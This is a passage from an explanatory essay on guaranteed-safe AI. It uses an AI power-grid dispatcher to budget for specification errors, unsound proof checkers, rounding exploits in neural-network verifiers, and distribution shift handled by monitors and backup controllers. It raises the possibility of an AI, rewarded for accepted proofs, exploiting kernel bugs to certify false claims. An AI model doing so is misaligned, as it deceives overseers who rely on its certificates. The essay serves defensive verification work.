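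Defining harm relative to a default utility still requires difficult choices. Suppose a 50-minute power cut that injures nobody has a utility of 0.95. The cut is harmless if the default is 0.9 but harmful if the default is 1. Or suppose the AI has to cut power to one of two districts, and a ventilator patient will die in whichever one it chooses. If the model assigns both outcomes the same utility, neither choice counts as harm, though the patient's family may consider the death a harm.

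Dalrymple and colleagues present the definition only as an appealing starting point. They note that the full definition of causation is more complicated, and that covering utilities and the later effects of an event in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge". The definition would shift some of the error budget from the specification to the world model, because the model would have to predict correctly what would have happened under schedules that the AI didn't choose, which no meter can record.

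### Specifications that are too strict

Another strategy is to write a conservative specification, so that meeting it is sufficient for safety but not necessary. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a proposal to require that an AI have no incentive to influence the outside world. This would rule out a dispatcher, whose job is to influence the grid. A milder rule would forbid any power cut longer than ten minutes in a district where a ventilator patient lives.

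This rule would forbid the 50-minute cut in which the patient dies, so it would shrink the gap. But every forbidden outcome counts as a harmful blackout in the budget, even though most half-hour cuts hurt nobody. If the rule lowers the gap from 0.00015 to 0.00005 and raises the certified residual from 0.0001 to 0.0006, the total rises from 0.001 to 0.0014. The dispatcher then fails the harm bound, although its behaviour is no more dangerous than before.

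The operator could lower the residual again by keeping more power stations in reserve, which uses more fuel and costs more money. Medical evidence that most such cuts are harmless would also help. A strict rule that forbids the AI from making these cuts could increase the risk of a large blackout, because dispatchers use brief, deliberate cuts to protect the rest of the grid when supply runs short.

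### How often formal specifications miss the intent

Most of the evidence on mistaken specifications comes from software. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap." Intent formalization means automatically translating informal intent into specifications a computer can check. A request to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could mean returning [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4]. Only the user knows which is intended, so Lahiri argues that the user is the only final authority on whether a specification is correct.

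Examples can partly check a specification, which should accept correct outputs and reject altered ones. Lahiri's earlier paper, *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024), applied this test to a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. Experts had rated the specification as strong. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, but not every shared element to appear in the result, so an empty result would always pass. The specification scored only 0.6 on the test with altered outputs.

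*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gave AI models 189 short programming tasks in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. For 52.3% of the tasks, the best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, wrote a specification that was neither too weak nor too strict. In *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026), the best model succeeded on 77.8% of 581 tasks from programming contests, and other frontier models on 51.1% to 57.8%. The tests included inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs. Success rates fell as the researchers added tests, so these figures may be too high. An AI judge missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

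People make such mistakes too. *CLEVER* (2025) is a benchmark of 161 problems in which an AI must prove that its specification is equivalent to a hidden one written by people. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited the benchmark with three AI systems and found that 80 of the 161 human specifications were arguably wrong. The benchmark's creators accepted every finding. In 48 cases, people had written the formula incorrectly, for example as "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". On the grid, this error would turn "if it is hotter than 35 °C, the backup controller runs" into "it is hotter than 35 °C and the backup controller runs", which is false on every cool day. In another 21 cases, people had most likely misread the problem. Thirteen further problems allowed a second defensible reading.

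By their own assessments, the AI systems in the audit wrote valid specifications for 87.0% to 98.8% of the problems. The researchers checked the assessments for the best system, whose mistakes were mostly missing constraints rather than logical errors. Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed human specifications. For most of the others, the AI systems proved that a program met the flawed specification.

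Benchmarks can also understate how good specifications are. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 164 problems, and the best model scored 28.05%. But to pass, a specification needed an AI-written proof that it accepted the correct output in every test case. Even with the best AI prover, only 30.49% of the researchers' own carefully reviewed specifications passed this stage, so much of the low score reflects the difficulty of the proofs.

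For the error budget, the most relevant failure is a specification that lets a faulty program pass. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models 903 faulty programs and their original requirements. A faithful specification should make verification fail. For each model, the researchers' tests classed the specification as faithful for only about a quarter of the programs. Most of the other specifications were malformed, wrong in some other way or too complicated to classify, but did not lead the verifier to accept a faulty program. The verifier accepted between 33 and 83 faulty programs per model, or about 4% to 9%. More than half of the specifications that let these programs pass described what the faulty code did instead of what the requirement asked for.

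*SWE-Proof* (2026) found similar problems in attempts to fix real software faults. In 81 of 500 attempts, the judges unanimously rejected the specification as unfaithful and found no other problem. One of these specifications left out the exact text that a program should return when a date causes an overflow, so a program that returned the wrong text would have passed verification.

Amster and colleagues developed a way to catch such mismatches. One AI model translates the formula into plain English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compares the translation with the requirement. The method caught 94.5% of the mismatches in Dafny and 88.4% in Lean, but it wrongly flagged about 8% of the faithful Dafny specifications. A regulator could use such a translation to check whether the limit of 50,000 customers applies to the region or to each substation.

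### Why a benchmark score is not a share

The operator can't put any of these percentages into the budget, because the share of 0.00015 limits the probability of harm in a year, while a benchmark measures the fraction of specifications that contain a mistake. To connect the two, the operator needs to know how likely a mistake is to cause harm, which no benchmark measures. If 5% of specifications were too weak, the gap would stay within its share only if such a weakness had at most a 0.003 probability of causing a harmful blackout in a year. Even a perfect score on 581 tasks would only show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate on similar tasks is below about 0.5%.

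Many benchmark failures are also irrelevant to the gap because the specification is too strict, which makes the system less useful but doesn't permit more harm. The tasks are mostly short and self-contained, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that theirs don't fully represent complex real-world projects. A grid specification would probably get far more expert review than a benchmark answer, but it would have to describe a far more complicated system.

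The most important difference is that benchmarks treat the written requirement as correct, so they can detect mistranslations and misreadings but not a hazard missing from the requirement. A formula that forbids cutting off more than 50,000 customers for more than an hour would be scored as correct because it matches the regulator's words, even though it permits the 50-minute cut during which the patient would die.

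This problem becomes more prominent as proofs become easier to produce, which fits Ammann's expectation that trust will come to depend on specifications and assumptions. In the audit by Sosso and colleagues, the best AI system proved programs correct for 92.3% of the problems with sound human specifications and no other defects, yet half of all the human specifications were flawed. Ammann's programme therefore seeks tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. On the grid, making proofs easier to produce might reduce the certified residual and verifier unsoundness, but it would not change the specification gap.

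### Keeping several specifications

Engineers who can't settle on one specification can keep several. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a guaranteed-safe system to have a set of specifications or a probability distribution over them. Suppose the grid's engineers consider three rules:

| Forbidden outcome | Weight | Certified limit per year |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50,000 customers lose supply for over an hour | 50% | 0.0001 |
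| More than 10,000 customers lose supply for over 30 minutes | 30% | 0.0004 |
| A district with a ventilator patient loses supply for over ten minutes | 20% | 0.0006 |

The weighted average is 0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.0004 + 0.2 × 0.0006 = 0.00029. Without a basis for the weights, the engineers must report the worst figure, 0.0006, as with the relay settings.

Both methods account for uncertainty about which of the three rules is right, but not for the chemical works, which none of the rules covers. The weights add up to 100%, as if one of the rules had to be correct. The engineers could reserve 1% for "none of these", but they can't certify a rule that nobody has written. In the worst case, harm would be certain if none of the rules were right, so this 1% alone would be ten times the harm bound.

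A list of possible world models can be incomplete in the same way, but engineers can compare those models' predictions with data. A specification makes no predictions, so the evidence for it has to come from what people say and choose. One approach is to use that evidence to learn a reward function, which gives outcomes a numerical score. Dalrymple and colleagues caution that most sources of data can't identify a unique reward function, even with an infinite amount of data. The learned function also depends heavily on assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects their preferences.

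In a dispute over values, a 30% weight on a patients' association's definition of harm measures the association's influence on the decision, not the probability that it is right. Ammann suggests that the affected groups could deliberate over acceptable risks, and that formal bargaining methods could combine their preferences.

Comparing several candidates can also help people work out what they want. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that generates several programs for a request, finds inputs for which their outputs differ and asks the user about them. In a study, 15 professional developers using it judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time, up from 40%. The grid's engineers could similarly ask the regulator whether the AI may cut off 40,000 customers for 50 minutes, since the first rule in the table permits this and the second forbids it. But this method would never lead them to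 ask about a ten-minute cut to the chemical works, because all three rules permit it. They are more likely to learn of that danger from accident records or the people who work there.

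## Certificates that are wrong

Verifier unsoundness, which means accepting a false bound, has the smallest share of the grid's budget, at 0.00005 (1 in 20,000) per year. Whether that is realistic depends on the kind of verifier, because being wrong means something different for a proof checker, a statistical test and an estimator.

### What a verifier's error term means

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing, such as standard test sets and automated searches for inputs that make the system fail. The higher levels differ in what their error term means:

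| Level | What the verifier offers | Meaning of its error term |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | An estimate that would cover every possible input if it ran forever | No limit at any finite time |
| 7 | The same, but searching first where trouble is most likely | No limit at any finite time |
| 8 | A formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite run | A stated failure probability, if the sampling assumptions hold |
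| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, or a proof that it is zero | Doubt about whether the checker is sound |
| 10 | A level 9 bound with a proof short enough for people to read and check | The same doubt, reduced by human readers |

A proof checker, at level 9 or 10, is a fixed program. A sound checker never accepts a false bound, however many certificates it processes. An unsound one will accept some false statements, and rerunning it on the same proof does not show whether the operator's certificate is one of them.

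A statistical verifier, at level 8, draws random years from the world model, runs the dispatcher in each and counts forbidden outcomes. If the model's true probability of a forbidden outcome were above 0.0001, the chance of seeing none in *n* simulated years would be less than (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, which falls to 0.00005 at about 99,000 years. A verifier that requires 99,000 simulated years without a forbidden outcome therefore has at most a 0.00005 chance of passing such a dispatcher. Simulating that many years may well be feasible, but even a dispatcher ten times safer than required has only a 37% chance of passing.

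The figure also depends on how the engineers use the test. If an AI proposes 100 dispatchers that all violate the bound, the chance that at least one passes can reach 0.005. The draws must be independent and cover the whole world model. If the model is a set of distributions, as with the uninspected relay settings, samples from one member give no information about the others. As with joint confidence, the operator must still decide whether to treat the method's error rate as a degree of belief.

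An estimator at level 6 or 7 is guaranteed to be right only in the limit. For example, one that explores weather patterns by slightly changing one day's weather at each step will eventually visit every pattern, but it may spend its first million steps in mild weather and show a steady, low risk until it reaches a heat wave. Without a bound on how long convergence takes, the only safe value for the verifier term is 1. Dalrymple and colleagues include asymptotic guarantees in their definition of guaranteed-safe AI, but say that strong guarantees need level 8, 9 or 10. A numerical budget also needs one of those levels.

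### Letting an untrusted AI search for the proof

A formal proof breaks an argument into small steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a listed rule. The trusted core of a proof checker, called the kernel, compares every step with the rules and rejects the proof at the first mismatch, no matter who wrote it. An AI that guesses badly wastes computing time, but a sound kernel won't accept its mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues compare finding and checking a proof to finding a needle in a haystack and confirming that it is a needle. They consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs because a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking. People then need to understand the checker but don't need to understand the proof.

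The proofs are now so long that hardly anyone could read them. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic's model Claude wrote in 11 days and that runs to 13 million lines of Lean. Anthropic ran a second check on the 29,511 theorems that the final result depends on.

Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) use the same division of labour for cryptographic software. One set of tools translates the program into Lean, AI provers find the proofs, and the Lean kernel checks each proof, "so AI output cannot compromise soundness". This holds only if the kernel is sound. A false statement has no valid proof, so an AI that keeps trying to prove one until something passes can succeed only through a bug. The error rate for proofs people write in good faith is therefore a poor guide to the error rate for proofs selected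 because they passed. This worry is mostly theoretical so far. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone asked it to.

The operator has to trust more than the kernel. The axioms must be consistent, since a contradiction would make every statement provable. Hales explains that mathematicians can translate a logic close to Lean's into ordinary set theory with some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets, so inconsistency is a remote concern for a power grid operator. The compilers and hardware used for the kernel and the dispatcher must work, and the software must behave as its mathematical description predicts. No kernel can detect a formula that fails to express what people meant. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) documents this problem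 in AI translations of mathematics into Lean.

### Soundness bugs in Rocq and Lean

The developers of the proof assistant Coq (renamed Rocq in 2025) keep a public list of critical bugs in its stable releases since version 8.0. About one has been found per year on average. Suppose each bug goes unnoticed for five years, so that a typical release contains about five of them. The kernel is then almost certainly imperfect, but this is only weak evidence that a particular certificate is wrong, because an honest proof would have to trigger one of the bugs by accident.

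Two recent entries in security databases show how such bugs work. Rocq normally enforces a hierarchy of "universes", which blocks paradoxes of self-reference, but users can switch the check off inside one module. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-72714*, in versions up to 9.2.0 the kernel could leave the check off after the module closed, while the status command reported it as on. A user could then prove a contradiction, and from it any statement. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* describes a different fault, in which the command that lists a proof's assumptions does not report that the check was disabled. Rocq's separate checker, coqchk, rejects the resulting file. An operator who relied only on the list of assumptions could therefore accept a false certificate that coqchk would have caught.

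Discoveries of serious bugs in Lean's kernel increased abruptly in the summer of 2026. Breitner recalls that people had found very few for years, until AI models became good at looking for them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits one discovery to Patrick Hulin and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting that bug required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, so it didn't affect the recommended procedure for checking proofs from strangers.

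On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture holds that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1 always leads to 1. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that Lean's kernel dropped certain unused parameters from a definition and therefore never checked them. The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a minimal example of the bug.

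The false proof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. Nanoda checked the parameters that Lean missed, but the week-old version Kumar used had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both flaws. Updating both programs would have stopped it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) recommends such updates for users who must guard against malicious proofs.

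The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from August, lists five confirmed soundness fixes, including the two from July. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), from September, adds fixes for three bugs that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found with the company's internal models, which makes eight in about eight weeks. Nanoda is known to have accepted false proofs based on two of the eight. This sample is small and unusual, because people were hunting for bugs. If it were typical, a false proof that passed Lean would have a 25% chance of passing nanoda too, far higher than if the two checkers failed independently.

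Second checkers evidently stop some false proofs, though less reliably than their independent code suggests. On 30 July, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had let through. He compared storing proofs for a second check to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. Two days later, however, de Moura reported that OpenAI had helped find further mistakes in the Lean kernel and that nanoda caught all of them.

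The September bugs all required a deliberately constructed input, so they hardly affect the chance that an ordinary certificate is false. They matter much more for a certificate from an AI that was rewarded for getting proofs accepted. In either case, the grid operator can store the proof and recheck it with each new version of the kernel. If the proof still passes after a bug is fixed, that bug can't have been the reason it passed before.

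There is little direct evidence on how often accepted results are false. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released together, about 45% of them with some Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the roughly 397 papers without Lean code, or 0.8%, because of a sign error. It has retracted none of the other 325 or so, but by the rule of three this only limits their error rate to about 0.9%, even if people have found every error. On these figures, the two groups could easily be equally reliable. The 0.9% limit is also 180 times the verifier's share of the error budget.

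### Checkers that come with their own proof

Lean's developers have responded by verifying the checker itself. Claude wrote a new kernel called con-leche and proved it consistent under Breitner's supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction if the set theory is consistent. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, people rushed to check it with con-leche.

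This rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm, but errors could still enter in two ways. The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, so a bug in that kernel could have hidden a mistake in con-leche. And con-leche runs on Lean's compiler and runtime, the supporting code that manages memory and large numbers. One of the three bugs in the September notes was in that runtime. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make a counter overflow, corrupt the kernel's data and obtain a proof of a contradiction.

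To reduce the second risk, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the same compiler bug is very unlikely to exist in both languages. The operator can run the dispatcher's certificate through both versions. Lean's developers also want to verify parts of their compiler, and simpler kernels would make it easier to confirm that the checker's specification is right.

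### The gap between the proof and the running code

A theorem proved about a program can fail to hold for the program that actually runs. In a test described on kirancodes.me, an automated tool tried to crash file-compression software, which its developers had proved correct in Lean, by feeding it malformed files. The tool found no memory errors in the application's own code in 105 million runs, according to the figures quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). If the runs had been independent, this would limit such errors to about 1 in 35 million runs, but the evidence is weaker because the tool builds new inputs from old ones.

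The tool did find two faults in code that the proofs did not cover. A 156-byte file could make Lean's runtime write past its allocated memory, and an unverified component used the file size stated in an archive without checking it. A verified dispatcher could fail in the same way if a damaged meter file crashed the software that reads it. To claim that the certificate covers the real dispatcher, the operator would need proofs or other evidence for that software too.

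Faults of this kind can also make a proof look checked when it isn't. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying a tiny, meaningless proof of the theorem as correct. The trick used a flaw in Lean's function for cutting strings of text, not in the kernel's logic. The company found the flaw while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. Lean's September notes list a repair to the same function for a mismatch between its mathematical model and its runtime behaviour.

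Neural networks make the gap harder to close because verifiers often treat a network's arithmetic as exact, while real computers round. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, a computer that adds 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracts 100,000,000 gets 0, because it rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. Someone could build a network that multiplies this difference by a large weight, so that it behaves safely with one order of operations and dangerously with the other.

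In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that rounding error can be exploited in practice. They found inputs on which a trained network broke a guarantee that a verifier had given for it, and they constructed other networks that led a second kind of verifier to wrong results. Some verifiers allow for their own rounding and correctly bound what a network would compute with exact arithmetic, but they don't bound what the deployed network computes with rounded arithmetic. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the operations and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

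Verifiers also contain ordinary programming errors. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, trained networks to have known counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss. A sound verifier can never certify such a network, so every acceptance reveals a bug. The benchmark exposed bugs in leading verifiers.

These results don't give the probability that the dispatcher's certificate is false, because the researchers designed the networks to make verification go wrong. Rounding is unlikely to make a certificate false if the proof leaves a margin. If the proof shows that a line stays one degree below its limit, an error in the sixth decimal place can't make the conclusion false unless the network amplifies it enormously. The operator can require the verifier to bound that amplification for the exact hardware and software in use. The contractor who compresses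 the network for cheaper hardware would then need a new certificate.

Hardware can also fail or be attacked. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their chips. They mention a proposal to build sensors, memory and processors from simple modules, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and reveals tampering. Until such parts exist, a proof about the dispatcher's software does not cover hardware faults, so the verifier's share needs a separate allowance for them.

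### A second checker that may be perfect

A share of 0.00005 is hard to meet with a single verifier. Two verifiers could meet it more easily, but the operator can't simply multiply their error rates, because a certificate that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other. In 2012, Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a different product that is valid even when the two verifiers' failures are correlated.

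Their result concerns a safety system with two channels, such as two ways of shutting down a reactor, which fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. Channel A is complex and certainly fallible, with a known probability *p*ₐ of failing on a randomly selected demand. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail, however often it runs. Let *q* be the probability that it isn't perfect. Both channels can fail only if B is imperfect, so

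P(both fail) = P(B imperfect) × P(A fails | B imperfect) × P(B fails | A fails, B imperfect).

The first factor is *q*. The second is *p*ₐ, because whether B is perfect doesn't depend on which demand arrives. Nobody knows the third, so Littlewood and Rushby set it to 1, which assumes that an imperfect B always fails when A does. Therefore P(both fail) ≤ *p*ₐ × *q*.

On the grid, a demand is a certificate submitted for approval, and a channel fails if it accepts a false bound. Suppose the main verifier, a large program for analysing neural networks, does this for 1 certificate in 100, and there is a 0.005 probability that the small proof checker behind it has any flaw that could make it accept a false bound. If the operator deploys the dispatcher only when both accept, the probability of deploying it with a false bound is at most

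0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005,

which is exactly the verifier's share. The official Lean kernel of early 2026 couldn't have served as the second channel, since it is now known to have been imperfect. Con-leche is a better candidate, although the 0.005 would still be a judgement.

This result applies to one demand. If the operator certifies a new dispatcher every day for a year and the main verifier's failures are independent, the probability that the verifier accepts at least one false bound is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97%. The product then rises to about 0.0049, nearly 100 times the share. It never exceeds 0.005, however many certificates there are, because a perfect checker stops every false one.

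Both channels must also cover the whole claim. If they analyse the original network but the contractor installs a compressed one, even a perfect checker gives no protection. The operator then has to add the probability of such a shared failure to the product of the two channels' failure probabilities, which already uses up the whole share of the error budget.

### When both numbers are uncertain

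The product also assumes that the assessor knows *p*ₐ and *q*. In practice both are uncertain, and the uncertainties may be related. For example, an assessor who has misunderstood Lean's logic may be too optimistic about both verifiers. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) derives limits that hold however the uncertainties are related.

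Suppose the assessor is 99% confident that *p*ₐ is below 0.01 and 99% confident that *q* is below 0.005. In the worst case, the same 1% of doubt applies to both, and within it the main verifier always fails and the checker is certainly imperfect. The probability that both accept a false bound is then at most

0.99 × 0.00005 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01,

or 200 times the share. Littlewood and Povyakalo note that this limit usually comes out close to the smaller of the two doubts. To bring it down to 0.00005, the assessor would need more than 99.99% confidence in at least one of the numbers.

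The limit is much lower if the assessor can rule out extreme values of *p*ₐ and *q*. If *p*ₐ is certainly below 0.1 and *q* certainly below 0.05, the 1% of doubt adds at most 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.00005. Adding the earlier 0.99 × 0.00005 gives a limit of about 0.0001, twice the share. But the assessor has to be certain of both outer limits, and certainty about *q* is hard to justify for a new checker.

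Assessors sometimes multiply deliberately pessimistic figures and hope that the pessimism makes up for any connection between their doubts. Littlewood and Povyakalo show that the product is safe if each figure is at least the assessor's average estimate plus one standard deviation. The grid's 0.01 for *p*ₐ would qualify if the average estimate were 0.004 and the standard deviation 0.006, and its 0.005 for *q* would qualify if they were 0.002 and 0.003. Their sharper formula takes the square root of the squared average plus the variance for each number, then multiplies the results. With these estimates it gives about 0.000026, roughly half the share.

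Engineers can test the first number by submitting certificates they know to be false, much as Zhou and colleagues did with hidden counterexamples. If the main verifier rejects 299 in a row, this supports a limit of 0.01 with 95% confidence, provided they resemble the false certificates an AI would submit. The same test can't establish the second number, because no finite series of correct rejections shows that a checker will never accept a false proof.

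## Changes in the world after deployment

Even if every checker accepts a certificate, it still describes the grid as it was when the engineers validated their world model. The budget allows a probability of 0.0003 per year that conditions leave the validated range and a harmful blackout follows. Work before release can't settle this term, because it concerns events that haven't happened yet.

The term also grows with time. Suppose a relevant change, such as a new kind of load or a new market rule, has a 10% chance of happening each year. If nobody updates the model, the chance that it no longer fits the grid is 10% after one year, 41% after five and 65% after ten.

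Dalrymple and colleagues advise assuming that shift will occur. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) goes further, citing the view that an effective model *should* change the world, so shift is a sign that the system is working. For example, a dispatcher that makes electricity cheaper and more reliable gives data centres a reason to move to the region, and they bring the kind of load that the world model doesn't describe.

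### How much change a guarantee can absorb

In the distance form of the bound, this term is the total variation distance between the validated grid and the deployed one. Putting a number on it therefore requires a limit on how far conditions can change. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) shows what guarantee such a limit provides for conformal prediction, a method that sets an error margin from a predictor's past errors.

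The usual guarantee requires exchangeable data, which means that shuffling the observations would not change their joint probabilities. A grid where demand rises every year violates this. Barber and colleagues give each past observation *i* a fixed weight between 0 and 1, usually lower for older data, and choose the margin from the weighted errors. If α is the permitted failure probability, they prove that

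P(next error exceeds the margin) ≤ α + Σ *w̃*ᵢ · TV(*R*, *R*ⁱ).

Here *R* is the sequence of prediction errors, including the next one. *R*ⁱ is the same sequence recalculated after swapping observation *i* with the next observation. *w̃*ᵢ is the weight of observation *i*, divided by one plus the sum of all the weights. If the swaps don't change the probabilities, the sum in the formula is zero and the ordinary guarantee holds. The theorem holds without any assumption about the data, but nobody can calculate the sum in the formula without knowing something about how the data change.

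Suppose the observations are independent, their distribution moves by a distance of at most ε per step, and each weight is ρ times the weight of the observation after it. The extra failure probability is then at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). A smaller ρ discounts old data faster and reduces this figure, but it also leaves less data for setting the margin. If α is below 1 − ρ, the margin becomes infinite. The best total limit is therefore the smallest value of

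(1 − ρ) + 2ε/(1 − ρ),

which is 2√(2ε). To guarantee even a single forecast with a failure probability of 0.0003, ε would have to be about 1 in 89 million per step. No grid operator could show from data that conditions change so slowly.

For a sudden change *k* steps ago, with stable conditions since, the extra failure probability is at most ρᵏ. With ρ at 0.99, this bound starts close to 1 and falls below 0.0003 after 807 observations, but α can't be lower than 0.01. Raising ρ to 0.9999 allows α to be as low as 0.0001, but the bound, which again starts close to 1, then takes about 81,000 observations to fall below 0.0003, or nine months of readings taken every five minutes.

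Barber and colleagues tested their method on Australian electricity records from 1996 to 1999, predicting how much power would flow between New South Wales and Victoria. Error margins meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so only 85.2% of the time when all past data counted equally. Most of the shortfall came from a long stretch in the middle of the records, when the flow was more erratic. Giving data 1% less weight for each step back in time raised the figure to 89.0%. When the researchers shuffled the records, which removes any drift, the unweighted method reached 89.9%.

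This result is good for a 10% failure target but not for a very small one. The loss from drift adds to the permitted failure probability instead of multiplying it, so one extra percentage point raises 10% to 11% but raises 0.03% to 1.03%, about 34 times as much. Barber and colleagues point out this weakness and give a multiplicative bound that needs stronger assumptions. They also note that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if the new conditions bear no resemblance to the old ones. The data centres that all disconnect in the same second are such a case.

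### Predicting conditions that nobody has recorded

Sometimes engineers know what kind of change to expect. In *covariate shift*, the proportions of different inputs change, but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. For example, hot days might make up 5% of the records and 20% of the days after deployment, while a line at a given temperature still sags by the same amount. Barber and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Tibshirani and others that weights each record by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. In this example, each hot day gets a weight of 4, and every other day gets a weight of about 0.84.

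The engineers must know these ratios or approximate them well. If the records stop at 35 °C, they contain no data at 39 °C to weight more heavily. The method also can't account for the data centres, because they change how the grid responds to a voltage dip.

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied what a learner can achieve with outcomes from the old conditions but only inputs from the new ones. They considered three assumptions:

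- The inputs have similar distributions before and after the change.
- Some classifier available to the learner has a low error both before and after.
- The change is a covariate shift.

They proved that covariate shift together with only one of the other two assumptions does not guarantee success for any learning method that sees no outcomes from the new conditions. Reweighting can also greatly improve the result on one task and badly damage it on another, even when the two tasks look identical in the learner's data.

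An example from the grid shows why such limits exist. Suppose engineers know from forecasts that the grid will operate at 39 °C, but they have no record of any line above 35 °C. At 39 °C, the lines might stay clear of the trees or might touch them. The records and forecasts are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only those data gives the same answer and must be wrong in one case. Covariate shift holds in both, since the relation between temperature and sag doesn't change.

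More data from the new inputs can help, but the amount needed may be enormous. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions about how the old and new conditions relate, the total sample size needed can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows. In some settings, most of that sample can be inputs without outcomes, which are often much cheaper to collect. For the dispatcher, these would be weather and load readings without a record of what the lines did.

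These are worst-case results about learning from data. An engineer who knows the formula for how a metal expands can predict something about its behavior at 39 °C without measuring it there. The guarantee then depends on the formula, and the error budget has to include any doubt about whether the formula still holds at 39 °C.

### Watching for change and handing over control

An operator who can't limit how far conditions will move can try to notice when they do. A monitor compares the grid with the model's assumptions, and a backup controller takes over when it raises an alarm. After a relevant change, harm can come about because the monitor misses the change or because a blackout happens before the backup has control. If the backup itself is safe, then

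P(harm through shift) ≤ P(relevant change) × [P(missed alarm) + P(harm before the backup takes over)],

where both probabilities in the brackets are conditional on a change. The formula treats every missed change as a harmful blackout.

With a 10% yearly chance of change and a 2% chance of a missed alarm, misses alone contribute 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, twice the entire harm bound. If the operator reduces the miss rate to 0.2% and the chance of harm during the handover to 0.1%, the total is

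0.1 × (0.002 + 0.001) = 0.0003,

which just fits the share.

Engineers can at least partly measure the two small numbers. By the rule of three, 1,500 staged changes without a miss would support the 0.2% miss rate with 95% confidence, and 3,000 staged handovers without harm would support the 0.1% rate of harm. A simulator could run these tests in a reasonable time. But engineers can stage only the kinds of change they have thought of, and a monitor may be much worse at detecting others.

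However, the 10% is a judgement. Suppose the operator bases it on four relevant changes in the past 40 years. If changes occur at random at a constant rate, a 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 3% to 26% per year. At 26%, the same monitor and backup would give a yearly risk of 0.00078, more than twice the share. Even this interval assumes that the next few years will resemble the past 40, when no AI dispatched the grid and no data centres were moving in. With monitoring, each extra percentage point in the rate adds only 0.00003 to the yearly risk, so an error in the estimate matters less.

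False alarms also add risk. If the monitor raises one false alarm per year and the handover carries the same 0.1% risk, false alarms add 0.001, which equals the whole harm bound. The operator therefore can't fix missed alarms simply by making the monitor extremely sensitive, unless handovers are much safer under normal conditions than after a change.

### How well monitors perform

In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021), Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues proved a system safe under explicit assumptions, then built a monitor for each one to estimate the probability that the assumption currently holds. They then combined these estimates. One way to do this is to multiply them, which relies on a form of independence.

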